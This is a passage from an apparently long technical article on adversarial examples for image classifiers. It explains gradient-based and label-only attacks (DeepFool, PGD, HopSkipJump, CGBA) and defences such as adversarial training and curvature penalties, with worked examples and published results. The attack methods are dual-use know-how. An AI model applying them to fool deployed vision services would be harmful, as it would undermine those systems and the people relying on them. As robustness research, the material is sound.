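and its length is |F|/‖g‖. With a score gap of 2 and a gradient norm of 10, the estimated distance to the boundary is 0.2.

In a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, so the gap at the new point is usually not zero. DeepFool recomputes the gap and gradient and takes another step until the label changes. Since the steps can converge on the boundary without crossing it, the method makes the total perturbation 2% longer. With two labels, this iteration is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

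In the two-pixel ReLU network, a search from the dark image (0.45, 0.1) takes two steps. F is −1.25 there and its gradient is (3, 4), so the first step has length 0.25 and leads to (0.6, 0.3). This step crosses into the lower right piece, where F rises more slowly, so F is still −0.2 at the end of it. A second step with the new gradient, (1, 4), reaches the boundary. The total perturbation has length 0.295, about 6% more than the shortest possible one.

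DeepFool does worse on the bright image (0.6, 0.8), where the linear estimate of 0.64 is too long. The first step lands well inside the dark region, and the method stops there. Moving back along the step until the label changes again would shorten the perturbation to 0.39.

With more than two labels, DeepFool computes a gap and a gradient for every other label and moves toward the boundary with the smallest estimated distance. This may not be the boundary of the label with the second-highest logit. If that label has a gap of 1 and a gradient norm of 4, its estimated distance is 0.25, while a label with a gap of 2 and a gradient norm of 10 has an estimated distance of 0.2. For a linear classifier, the region around the image is a convex polytope, and the rule finds its nearest face exactly. For a deep network, the polytope is an approximation that changes at every step, and Moosavi-Dezfooli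 and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss the shortest perturbation.

### How much do several steps gain over one?

DeepFool typically needed fewer than three steps. The table gives the average L2 norm of the perturbation as a percentage of the image's norm, with results for the L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues in the last column.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS search |
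|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% | 100% | 25% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 11% | 39% | 12% |
| NiN, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 12% | 2.4% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 13% | 3.9% |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27% | 3.5% | not given |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% | 4.7% | not given |

FGSM's perturbations are about 4 to 5 times as long as DeepFool's on the small networks, and 13 and 25 times as long on the ImageNet networks. But these ratios overstate the benefit of repeated steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, and most images need a smaller one. FGSM is also designed to keep the max norm small, not the L2 norm. When the researchers measured both attacks in the max norm on the four small networks, FGSM's perturbations were only 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's.

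*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) made a fairer comparison by choosing the smallest successful FGSM step for each image. On five networks, the median FGSM perturbation was 2.1 to 4.3 times as long as DeepFool's in the L2 norm. The choice of norm may explain part of this gap, so taking several steps instead of one probably shortens the perturbation by a factor of two or three on such networks. The gain can be much smaller. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's ship-and-plane network, following the first gradient led to the boundary at 1.06 times the shortest distance, so later steps could shorten the perturbation only slightly.

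### Many small steps within a fixed limit

DeepFool looks for a short perturbation, but many attackers only need one that stays within a size limit ε. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, describe two standard attacks for this purpose, the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent (PGD). Both repeat small FGSM steps of size α:

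xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α·sign(g(xₖ))).

Here g is the gradient of the loss at the current point, and "clip" moves any pixel value that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. PGD starts from several random points within the limit. Different starting points can lead to different peaks of the loss, and the attacker keeps the best result.

Each step treats the network as linear, but only over a short distance. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. Over a single step of length s, the linear prediction can be wrong by at most ½Ls². If the attacker divides the same distance into K steps and computes a new gradient for each, the errors add up to at most

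K · ½L(s/K)² = Ls² / (2K).

Ten steps therefore reduce the bound to a tenth. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at its creases, which violates the assumption about L, but a gradient computed nearby is still usually a better guide than one computed further away. So an attack that takes repeated steps can succeed on a network that is too nonlinear for FGSM.

PGD keeps raising the loss within the limit, so it doesn't stop when it reaches the boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ran a similar search with an L2 limit of 0.5 on an image only 0.178 from the boundary, and it returned an adversarial example at a distance of 0.494. Its direction was only 12.7 degrees away from the shortest path, so most of the extra length probably lay beyond the boundary. They object that such a search underestimates how vulnerable the network is. This matters for measuring robustness, but an attacker who accepts any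 perturbation up to 0.5 has succeeded.

With discrete inputs such as text, an attacker cannot take an arbitrarily small step along the gradient, and the gradient may poorly predict the effect of replacing a whole word.

### Following the boundary with labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels cannot tell from a single image where the boundary is, because nearby images all get the same label. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues therefore starts from an image on the other side of the boundary. If any wrong label will do, this is random noise that the network labels differently from the original image. For a targeted attack, which needs a particular wrong label, it is a photograph with that label. The attack then repeats three steps.

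1. It takes a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original image.
2. If the new point still has a wanted label, it takes a small step towards the original image.
3. If the label is still right, it keeps the new point. Otherwise it returns to the previous one.

The attack also uses the sideways steps to test whether the boundary is flat. Near a flat boundary, about half of them should stay on the wanted side. If far fewer do, the attack shortens its steps to a scale on which the boundary is nearly flat, so the boundary does not have to be flat over long distances. The walk ends when it can no longer move towards the image without losing the label.

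On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's median perturbation was about 15% longer than DeepFool's and less than a third as long as FGSM's. But it needed 1.2 million label queries per image to converge, whereas DeepFool needed about 7 evaluations of the network and 37 gradient computations. An attack can therefore find a nearby boundary point using only labels, but using gradients takes thousands of times less computation.

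Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only the top name that each returned. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. Most perturbations were much larger, and some were visible as slight noise, but most altered pictures still looked almost the same as the originals.

### Estimating the normal from labels

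When a step of the Boundary Attack fails, the attacker learns that the boundary lies in that direction, but the attack barely uses this information. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both successful and failed steps to estimate the boundary's normal. Each round has three parts.

1. A binary search along the line from the current point to the original image finds a point close to the boundary.
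2. The attack tests the labels at B points around it, each a short distance δ away in a random direction. It averages these directions, reversing those that lead to an unwanted label.
3. It moves along the average into the wanted region, and halves the step until the label is right.

The components along the normal add up in the average, while the others tend to cancel. For a flat boundary in n dimensions, and B much smaller than n, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is about

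√(2B / (πn)).

The attack begins with B = 100. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, the cosine is then about 0.02, so the estimate is almost perpendicular to the normal. It is still about eight times as well aligned as a single random direction, which is enough for gradual progress. To get within 45 degrees of the normal, an attacker would need about 236,000 labels for a picture of this size and about 4,800 for a CIFAR-10 picture. This fits the conjecture of Chen and colleagues that the number of queries required depends on the input dimension and the smoothness of the boundary.

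Their theory states the smoothness assumption explicitly. If L again limits how fast the gradient changes, then L/‖g‖ is an upper limit on the curvature of the boundary. Call it κ. The cosine between the average estimate (over many repetitions) and the true normal is at least

1 − (9/8)·(κδn)².

Chen and colleagues set δ to roughly D/n, where D is the current distance from the original image. The bound then becomes 1 − (9/8)(κD)², which is positive only if the radius of curvature, 1/κ, is more than about 1.06 times D. Early in a targeted attack, D is large, so the bound may not be positive, in which case the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

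In practice the method can tolerate more curvature than the bound allows, because the bound is based on the most strongly curved direction. A random direction mixes all the principal directions, so a few strongly curved ones have little effect if the average curvature is low. Fawzi and colleagues found that most principal curvatures near images are close to zero, and Paiton and colleagues found less curvature within random subspaces than within subspaces of adversarial directions. Both results favour attacks that probe in random directions.

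The table compares the two attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It gives the median L2 norm of the perturbation after a fixed number of queries, using the same 100 images for both.

| Goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 36.9 | 32.0 | 2.7 |
| Any wrong label | HopSkipJump | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.84 |
| A particular label | Boundary Attack | 87.5 | 82.9 | 40.9 |
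| A particular label | HopSkipJump | 72.0 | 38.8 | 11.0 |

A norm of 0.84 amounts to a change of about half a brightness step per value, which is invisible, while a norm of 11.0 amounts to about seven steps. At the time, Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute, enough for 20,000 queries in 11 minutes. Targeted attacks are harder partly because only one label counts as success and partly because the search starts from an unrelated photograph.

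### Attacks that assume a flat boundary

SurFree, an attack from 2021, uses flatness in a different way. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) explains that SurFree works in a two-dimensional plane and moves along a semicircle towards the original image. The semicircle's diameter is the line from the image to the current boundary point. If the boundary is a straight line in this plane, the semicircle crosses it at the point nearest to the image. This follows from Thales' theorem, by which lines from any point on a semicircle to the ends of its diameter meet at a right angle.

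In the first two-pixel classifier, the boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 3. Suppose the image is (0.6, 0.8) and the attacker has found the boundary point (1, 0), 0.89 away from the image. The semicircle between them crosses the boundary again at (0.36, 0.48), the boundary point nearest the image, at a distance of 0.4. The attacker can find this crossing with a binary search along the semicircle, without scores or gradients.

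If the boundary bends, the crossing may not be the nearest point. But every other point on the semicircle is closer to the image than the current boundary point is, because a circle's diameter is its longest chord. Any of these points with a wanted label is therefore an improvement, and the boundary's flatness affects only the size of that improvement.

The choice of plane matters more when there are many dimensions. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance 1 from a 224 by 224 image, and the attacker has a boundary point at distance 10. In a plane through the image, that point and a random direction, the best boundary point is typically only 0.03% closer than the attacker's. If the plane contains the true normal instead, the best point is at distance 1. With a normal estimated from 100 labels, it is about 2% closer than the attacker's. CGBA (2023) uses such an estimate to choose the plane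 for its semicircle, and a variant, CGBA-H, is better suited to targeted attacks.

Swaminathan and Akgün, in their 2026 study of loops, group GeoDA (2020) with SurFree and CGBA as attacks that exploit the boundary's normals, its low average curvature or its surface. If a boundary were perfectly flat, an attacker would need only one accurate normal, and could move along it from the original image until the label changed. The method works only if the boundary near the image has the same normal as the point where the attacker measured it, which may be far away. An attack that estimates a new normal in each round needs the boundary to be flat only over shorter distances.

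### A start that ignores the boundary

Swaminathan and Akgün argue that gathering detailed information about the boundary is a poor use of queries when the search is still far from the original image. Their 2025 attack starts from a photograph with the wanted label and blends it with the original image, first as a whole and then in smaller patches. The blending mostly preserves the photograph's edges, such as the outlines of objects. They expect the network to keep assigning the wanted label as long as these edges remain. After 25 failed attempts in a row, the attack switches to CGBA-H.

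This first stage needs only a region wide enough for long moves inside it, and the boundary does not have to be flat. In one example, 15 queries brought a picture labelled "bee-eater" about 20% closer to a photograph of a spoonbill. Across four networks, the attack needed 251 queries on average to reduce the distance by 60%, compared with 845 for the next fastest method.

The following medians come from 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet-50 and a particular wrong label in each case.

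| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 86.8 | 83.3 | 79.6 |
| CGBA | 80.7 | 48.7 | 6.6 |
| CGBA-H | 58.8 | 22.8 | 4.2 |
| Edge-preserving start, then CGBA-H | 41.1 | 18.3 | 4.0 |

Swaminathan and Akgün's figures for HopSkipJump are hard to believe. Chen and colleagues reported 38.8 after 5,000 queries and 11.0 after 20,000, with the same type of network and the same norm. On VGG-16, Swaminathan and Akgün's median stays at exactly 85.219 from 5,000 queries to 20,000, which suggests that many runs had stalled. CGBA-H is probably the better attack, since its 4.2 is also well below the original 11.0, but the two results come from different images.

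The edge-preserving start helps most when queries are scarce. Even then, a perturbation with a norm of 41.1 changes each value by about 27 brightness steps, which is easy to see. By 20,000 queries the advantage has almost gone, and on a vision transformer plain CGBA reached a norm of 4.3, compared with 5.0 for the combined attack.

### Does an attack need a connected region?

A gradient attack needs a wrong label near the image, whether the region with that label has one part or several. Connectedness does not make the boundary closer to the image. In the ship-and-plane network, chains of straight lines connect all the correctly classified ships in the test set, yet Yousefzadeh and O'Leary describe one image 0.178 from the boundary and another 2.14 away. No attack on the second image can succeed with an L2 limit of 0.5.

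A small separate region near an image can also make it easy to attack. In the first two-pixel classifier, the bright image (0.6, 0.8) is 0.4 from the dark region. Suppose we also label every point within 0.05 of (0.69, 0.92) dark. This disc is separate from the original dark region, and its nearest point is 0.1 from the image. A straight line from the image in a random direction hits the disc about 11% of the time, so a few random attempts will probably find it. But an attacker who starts in the original dark region and follows its boundary in small steps will stop 0.4 from the image.

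Connectedness matters most for a search that must keep the same label as it moves from a distant starting point. If the starting point and the best adversarial example lie in separate parts of the region with that label, the search cannot get from one to the other in arbitrarily small steps that all keep the label. But real attacks take larger steps. HopSkipJump's first attempted jump is as long as the current distance to the image, and its binary search does not check every point on the line. The attack can therefore move from one part of a region to another without the attacker noticing.

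When an attack accepts any wrong label, its search can move through all the classification regions other than the image's own. The path experiments tested whether inputs with the same label are connected, so they do not directly apply to these attacks.

A local search can get stuck even in a connected region, such as the dark region of the two-pixel ReLU network. Suppose an attacker starts on the region's boundary at the right-hand edge of the square and moves along it towards the bright image (0.6, 0.8). The attacker's distance from the image falls steadily to 0.4 at (0.36, 0.48). The nearest dark point is 0.35 away, on the next stretch of boundary, but to get there the attacker must go around a corner at a distance of 0.401. A search that accepts only very small steps towards the image will stop before the corner, but a single step of 0.04 could jump past it.

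Similar traps seem to exist in real networks. Chen and colleagues warn that a targeted attack may end in a poor local minimum, and their convergence theorem, which assumes exact gradients, does not rule this out. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on the same image, the runs ended at essentially two different perturbations, though both were of similar length.

Swaminathan and Akgün state that attacks using predicted labels do not follow from connectivity alone, and that a boundary can pass close to images while the region stays connected. Path experiments by Fawzi and colleagues support this distinction. They found almost straight paths between photographs and adversarial examples with the same label, so a targeted attack probably has a short route inside the target region. But their algorithm was given both ends of the path and used the network's gradients to repair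 it. A hard-label attacker knows only the starting photograph and the image to approach, and even CGBA-H needed thousands of queries to get close.

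## If linearity helps the attacker, why are robust networks more linear?

Measurements show that adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against it, makes networks more linear near images. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) call this "somewhat surprising", because Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested in 2014 that neural networks are "too linear" to resist adversarial perturbations. On that view, a network that resists attack should bend more sharply around its training images.

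### A linear response can be steep or shallow

If a network is exactly linear around an image, the L2 distance to the boundary is the score gap divided by the gradient norm, as in DeepFool. For max-norm distance, the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Suppose two linear classifiers both have a score gap of 2 for the same image, but the gradient norm is 10 for the first and 1 for the second. The boundary is then 0.2 from the image for the first classifier and 2 for the second, so an attacker limited to a distance of 0.5 can fool only the first. Linearity makes the search easy in both cases because a single gradient gives the best direction, but whether the attack succeeds within the limit depends on the slope.

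The slope matters only relative to the gap. Dividing all the logits by 10 makes both the gradient and the gap ten times smaller, so the boundary stays where it is.

The slope also cannot be zero everywhere, because the label has to change somewhere between images of different classes. Suppose two such images are D apart, and the gap changes from F at one to −F at the other. The average slope along the line between them is then 2F/D. If the gradient is constant and points exactly along this line, the boundary is D/2 from each image. It cannot be farther from both, so a linear classifier can be as robust as these two images allow. It becomes fragile if the gradient also has a large component perpendicular to the line. If that component is nine times as large as the one along the line, the boundary is about D/18 from each image.

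### What FGSM training does

A calculation for logistic regression in the 2014 paper fits this answer. Let s be the score in favour of the correct label. The worst perturbation within max norm ε lowers s by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and adversarial training minimises the loss at this lower score. Logistic regression is linear whatever its weights are, so it can become more robust only by increasing s relative to the sum of the absolute weights, which is the score's slope under the max norm. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, unlike an ordinary penalty on large weights, the penalty from adversarial training fades once the lowered score is high enough to bring the loss close to zero.

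Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network can be nearly constant around each training image and still give different outputs for different images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST with the average of two losses, one for the original digit and one for an FGSM copy with ε = 0.25. They made new copies throughout training so that the attack always fitted the current network. The error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's mean confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4%. FGSM examples made against an ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while examples made against the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time.

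All these tests used the same one-step attack as the training, so they could not show whether the network was robust or had only become harder to attack in one step.

### Tests with stronger attacks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more passes through the data, using DeepFool examples. Starting from a trained network made it easier to isolate the effect of the adversarial examples. The table gives the network's accuracy under attacks that may change each pixel value by up to 4 brightness steps out of 255.

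| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

Before the extra training, nearly every image had an adversarial example within the limit, but a single gradient step missed many of them. Afterwards, twenty steps found hardly more adversarial examples than one step did. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe such networks as more robust but also "easier to fool", meaning that simple attacks work about as well as complex ones. The remaining adversarial examples are easier to find, but "easier to fool" is misleading because every attack in the table succeeds less often than before.

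They also measured the curvature of the loss around 100 test images by comparing its gradients at nearby points. Curvature fell sharply after the extra training, and cross-sections of the decision boundary looked flatter.

Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary itself in two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, one of which had adversarial training with perturbations of size 0.5. The table gives the number of images, out of 100, whose label changes within each distance along the first and tenth perpendicular directions that their search finds.

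| L2 norm | Ordinary network, first direction | Adversarial training, first direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

Adversarial training increased the typical distance to the boundary from 0.1–0.25 to 0.5–1. It also flattened the boundary, more so within the adversarial directions than within random ones. How a network was trained affected both distance and curvature more than its architecture or accuracy did.

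Paiton and colleagues found that the perturbations that still work also tend to carry more meaning, such as wheel-like shapes on a ship that the network then labels a car. We would expect this if training mainly removes slope in directions along which real images hardly differ, because an attacker then has to make the picture resemble the other class.

Sotoudeh and Thakur counted linear pieces with ExactLine, which finds every point along a line of inputs where the network's output bends. They compared ordinary networks with networks trained on PGD examples or by DiffAI, a method that aims for provable robustness. The robust networks, especially those trained with DiffAI, had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in the input. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer pieces cause robustness or result from it. The second is plausible, because a ReLU switches only when its weighted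 sum crosses zero. If training makes these sums change less as the image changes, fewer units switch over the same distance, and the slope of the output probably falls as well.

### How a bend brings the boundary closer

Lower curvature can also help directly. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes, g the gradient of the loss at the image, and ν the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, which is the fastest rate at which the loss curves upwards in any direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues assume that a quadratic function describes the loss well near the image. Over a distance r, the loss can then rise by at most ‖g‖r + ½νr². Setting this equal to c and solving for r gives a lower limit on the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation:

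(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the limit is 1 if there is no curvature, 0.5 if ν = 4, and 0.2 if ν = 40. The slope at the image is the same in all three cases, but upward curvature makes the loss climb faster, so the attacker reaches the boundary sooner.

The lower limit is exact if the gradient points in the most strongly curved direction. In the CIFAR-10 network, the average cosine between the gradient and this direction was 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore also benefits from the curvature.

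Measuring the curvature at the image gives only an estimate, because the curvature can be higher elsewhere. A proven upper limit that holds everywhere would turn the formula into a guarantee. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives such limits from the layers of a network. If no layer can increase the L2 distance between two inputs, the limit for the whole network is the sum of one term per layer, and training can penalise that sum.

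### Penalising curvature

The flattening could still be a by-product of adversarial training, with something else making the networks robust. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks for low curvature without training on adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, adds the following penalty to the ordinary loss ℓ:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

Here z is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1, and h is a short distance. The penalty is zero if the gradient is the same at both points. The penalty uses this direction because the loss tends to curve strongly along it, so checking thousands of others was unnecessary.

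Trained CIFAR-10 networks were trained further with CURE for 20 passes through the data. The attack was PGD with 20 steps, which could change each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels.

| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, unaltered | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
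| Wide ResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE achieves most of the benefit of adversarial training, but it falls 7.4 points short on ResNet-18, so "on par" in the paper's abstract is too generous. The robustness held up against PGD with 100 steps, which left the wide network with 41.1% accuracy. A gradient-free search found fewer adversarial examples than PGD, leaving accuracy at 44.5%.

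The experiment is good evidence that a smoother loss makes a network more robust, but it does not separate the effect of the logits' curvature from the effect of their slope. Even if the logits are exactly linear, the gradient of the loss changes as the classifier becomes less confident, and it changes faster if the logits are steep. A penalty on changes in that gradient therefore also favours logits with a smaller slope.

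### Why a linear loss implies a small slope

Qin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised both properties explicitly. Their measure γ is the largest error that the linear prediction of the loss makes anywhere within the size limit. If δ is the perturbation where this error occurs, training minimises

ℓ(x) + λγ + μ·|δ·∇ℓ(x)|,

where λ and μ set the strength of the penalties. The second term penalises nonlinearity, and the third penalises slope.

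They also showed that the second term limits the slope without help from the third. If p is the probability of the correct label, then for every perturbation δ within the limit,

|δ·∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √(2γ/p),

apart from the error of a quadratic approximation. Suppose p = 0.9 and γ = 0.1. The gradient can then predict a rise in the loss of at most 0.47, and the linear prediction can be wrong by at most another 0.1, so the loss rises by no more than 0.57. To change the label, it would have to rise by at least 0.59, because the probability of the correct label must fall to a half or less. If the approximation error is negligible, no perturbation within the limit can do this.

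This explains a good part of the puzzle. In the earlier example of a classifier with exactly linear logits, a perturbation reduced the gap from 5 to −5, and the linear prediction of the loss was wrong by about 4.9. If the same perturbation reduces a second linear classifier's gap only from 5 to 4, the error is about 0.005. By this measure the second classifier is a thousand times more linear, although the two differ only in slope. The 2014 account concerned logits, while many later measurements concern the loss. Paiton and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the curvature of the decision boundary, which depends only on the logits, and they also found flatter boundaries after adversarial training.

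The combined penalty worked slightly better than adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Against the strongest attack, with a limit of 8 brightness steps, a wide residual network reached 51.1% accuracy when trained with the penalty and 48.8% with adversarial training. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 brightness steps, the accuracies were 47.0% and 39.7%, though Qin and colleagues tested only 1,000 images. Their method needed only 2 gradient steps per image to find δ, while the adversarial training used 30. This cut the training time from 36 hours to 7 on the same hardware.

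### When the gradient misleads the attacker

A defence can leave the boundary close to an image but make the gradients a misleading guide to it. A gradient attack then fails even though adversarial examples remain nearby. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examines nine defences from one machine-learning conference that were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine relied on misleading gradients, and the paper describes attacks that get around them.

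*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, explains the three types of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues identified. Some defences include a step with no usable gradient. Others make the network or its input random, so the gradient varies from one run to the next. A third group repeatedly feeds the output of one computation into another, which can make gradients vanish or explode.

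Rounding the pixels is a simple example of a defence without a usable gradient. Suppose we round both pixels to the nearest 0.1 before they enter the first two-pixel classifier, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3. The output is now constant on small squares, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM does not change the image. But an attacker can ignore the rounding and use the gradient of the original classifier, (3, 4). From (0.6, 0.8), the label then changes after a distance of 0.42, compared with 0.40 without rounding.

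Gradients can also vanish without any defence. If we multiply all the logits of a network by 100, a gap of 2 between two logits becomes 200. The gradient of the loss can then be so small that it is rounded to zero in single precision, a common number format in deep learning. The boundary has not moved, and an attacker can still find it by using the gradient of the logits. Burfitt and colleagues saw something similar in networks they trained well beyond the point of lowest test loss. Far from the boundary, many gradients of the loss came out as zero, and FGSM became much less effective.

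A very small gradient can therefore mean either that the logits hardly change around the image, which makes the network robust, or that the loss is flat only because the network is very confident. More steps, a different loss or an attack without gradients can help tell these cases apart. Researchers often rely on a list of five warning signs, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the list does not cover every case, because defences that add random noise inside the network can pass it and still fail against an attack designed for them.

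### When FGSM training collapses

Adversarial training can produce misleading gradients if its attack is too weak. Qin and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 using different numbers of PGD steps, then attacked them with a stronger search that tried every wrong label as a target. Perturbations could change each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels.

| PGD steps during training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
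|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

The value of γ was around 10 after training with one or two steps, and around 0.1 with four or more. So the networks that failed completely were also far less linear around their training images.

FGSM training computes the loss at only one point, a full step away from each image. Suppose the loss along that step rises from 0.1 to 3 halfway, then falls back to 0.1 at the end. The training loss is low, but an attacker who takes half the step has an adversarial example. A network can thus reduce its training loss by making the loss curve along the step, without moving the boundary away from the image. This could not happen if the loss were linear, because the loss would then be highest at the end of the step.

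In this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, a network that had become robust suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks during training, though it may still appear robust to FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that it also affects other fast forms of adversarial training, including FGSM with a random first step. Stopping training early avoids the collapse but leaves the network less robust than it could be.

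Their remedy, GradAlign, trains a network to keep its gradient pointing in nearly the same direction at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy. This prevents the collapse and narrows the gap to multi-step training. It also slows training, because it requires differentiating an expression that already contains a gradient.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that a simpler method, adding random noise to the images during FGSM training, also prevents catastrophic overfitting. The noise apparently does this by making the network more locally linear. Noise without FGSM gives no such protection, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with noisy digits.

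### How robust are the networks?

Accuracy under attack means little without the attack's norm and size limit. The figures below come from networks trained with the local linearity penalty in 2019 and from the ResNet-50 that Paiton and colleagues measured in 2026.

| Network | Images | Limit | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, linearity penalty | CIFAR-10 | max norm 8/255 | 86.3% | 52.8% |
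| ResNet-152, linearity penalty | ImageNet | max norm 4/255 | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| ResNet-152, linearity penalty | ImageNet | max norm 16/255 | 51.2% | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L2 norm 0.5 | 90.8% | 65.4% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L2 norm 1 | 90.8% | 36.3% |

None of these results is a record for 2026, since Paiton and colleagues used an older, publicly available network. They also measured performance under attack on only 100 images. The two CIFAR-10 limits are not equivalent, because changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the limit of 0.5.

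On ImageNet with a limit of 16/255, every method that Qin and colleagues tested did poorly, with accuracies between 6.1% and 7.5%. They suspect that the limit is too generous, because the altered pictures contained visible parts of objects from other classes, which makes it unclear whether a new label is a mistake.

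## Why does the boundary lie so close to natural images?

Adversarial training moves the boundary several times further from CIFAR-10 images, even though the images and the number of input dimensions stay the same. An ordinary network's boundary is therefore closer than it has to be. Researchers have looked for the cause in the network's errors under noise, its random starting weights, the solutions that gradient descent tends to find, the arrangement of the data, and the features the network learns.

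### Errors under noise imply errors nearby

Image classifiers make some mistakes when the input contains random noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples are about as close to natural images as we would expect from these mistakes.

Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance r from an image, and we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Only the part of the noise along the boundary's normal can carry the image across. In any number of dimensions, this part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. The share μ of noisy copies that cross the boundary is therefore Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. Solving for the distance gives

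r = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise, σ√n, grows with the number of dimensions n, while the distance to the boundary stays the same at the same σ and error rate. In three dimensions, the noise is typically 0.17 long, which is less than the distance to the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 picture it is 5.5 long, and for a 224 by 224 colour picture it is 39 long, about 167 times the distance to the boundary.

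Ford and colleagues compared this formula with measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that gives a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

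Single images can fit the formula less well. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to one photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.25, and a search found one at 0.19. But another search found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, only 0.024 away. If the boundary were flat at that distance, 38% of the noisy copies would fall on the indri side, so either the network very often labels the noisy copies "indri", or that part of the boundary is far from flat.

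For the noisy copies themselves, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a limit on robustness without assuming that the boundary is flat. If a share μ of the copies are errors, and μ is below a half, then at least half of all the copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case because it keeps the errors as far away as the inequality allows. With σ = 0.1, a network could keep the median noisy copy 0.5 away from any error only if it misclassified fewer than about 3 copies in 10 million. Five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to this limit, so they could hardly become more robust around noisy images without making fewer errors in noise.

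Such errors are hard to remove. A CIFAR-10 network trained on images with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. Because of the link, accuracy in noise is also a simple check on defences, and several that relied on misleading gradients did not improve it. One exception to the link is an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a boundary that is not flat.

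A close boundary causes errors in noise, so those errors are evidence that the boundary is close. But this argument doesn't explain why training puts the boundary so close to natural images.

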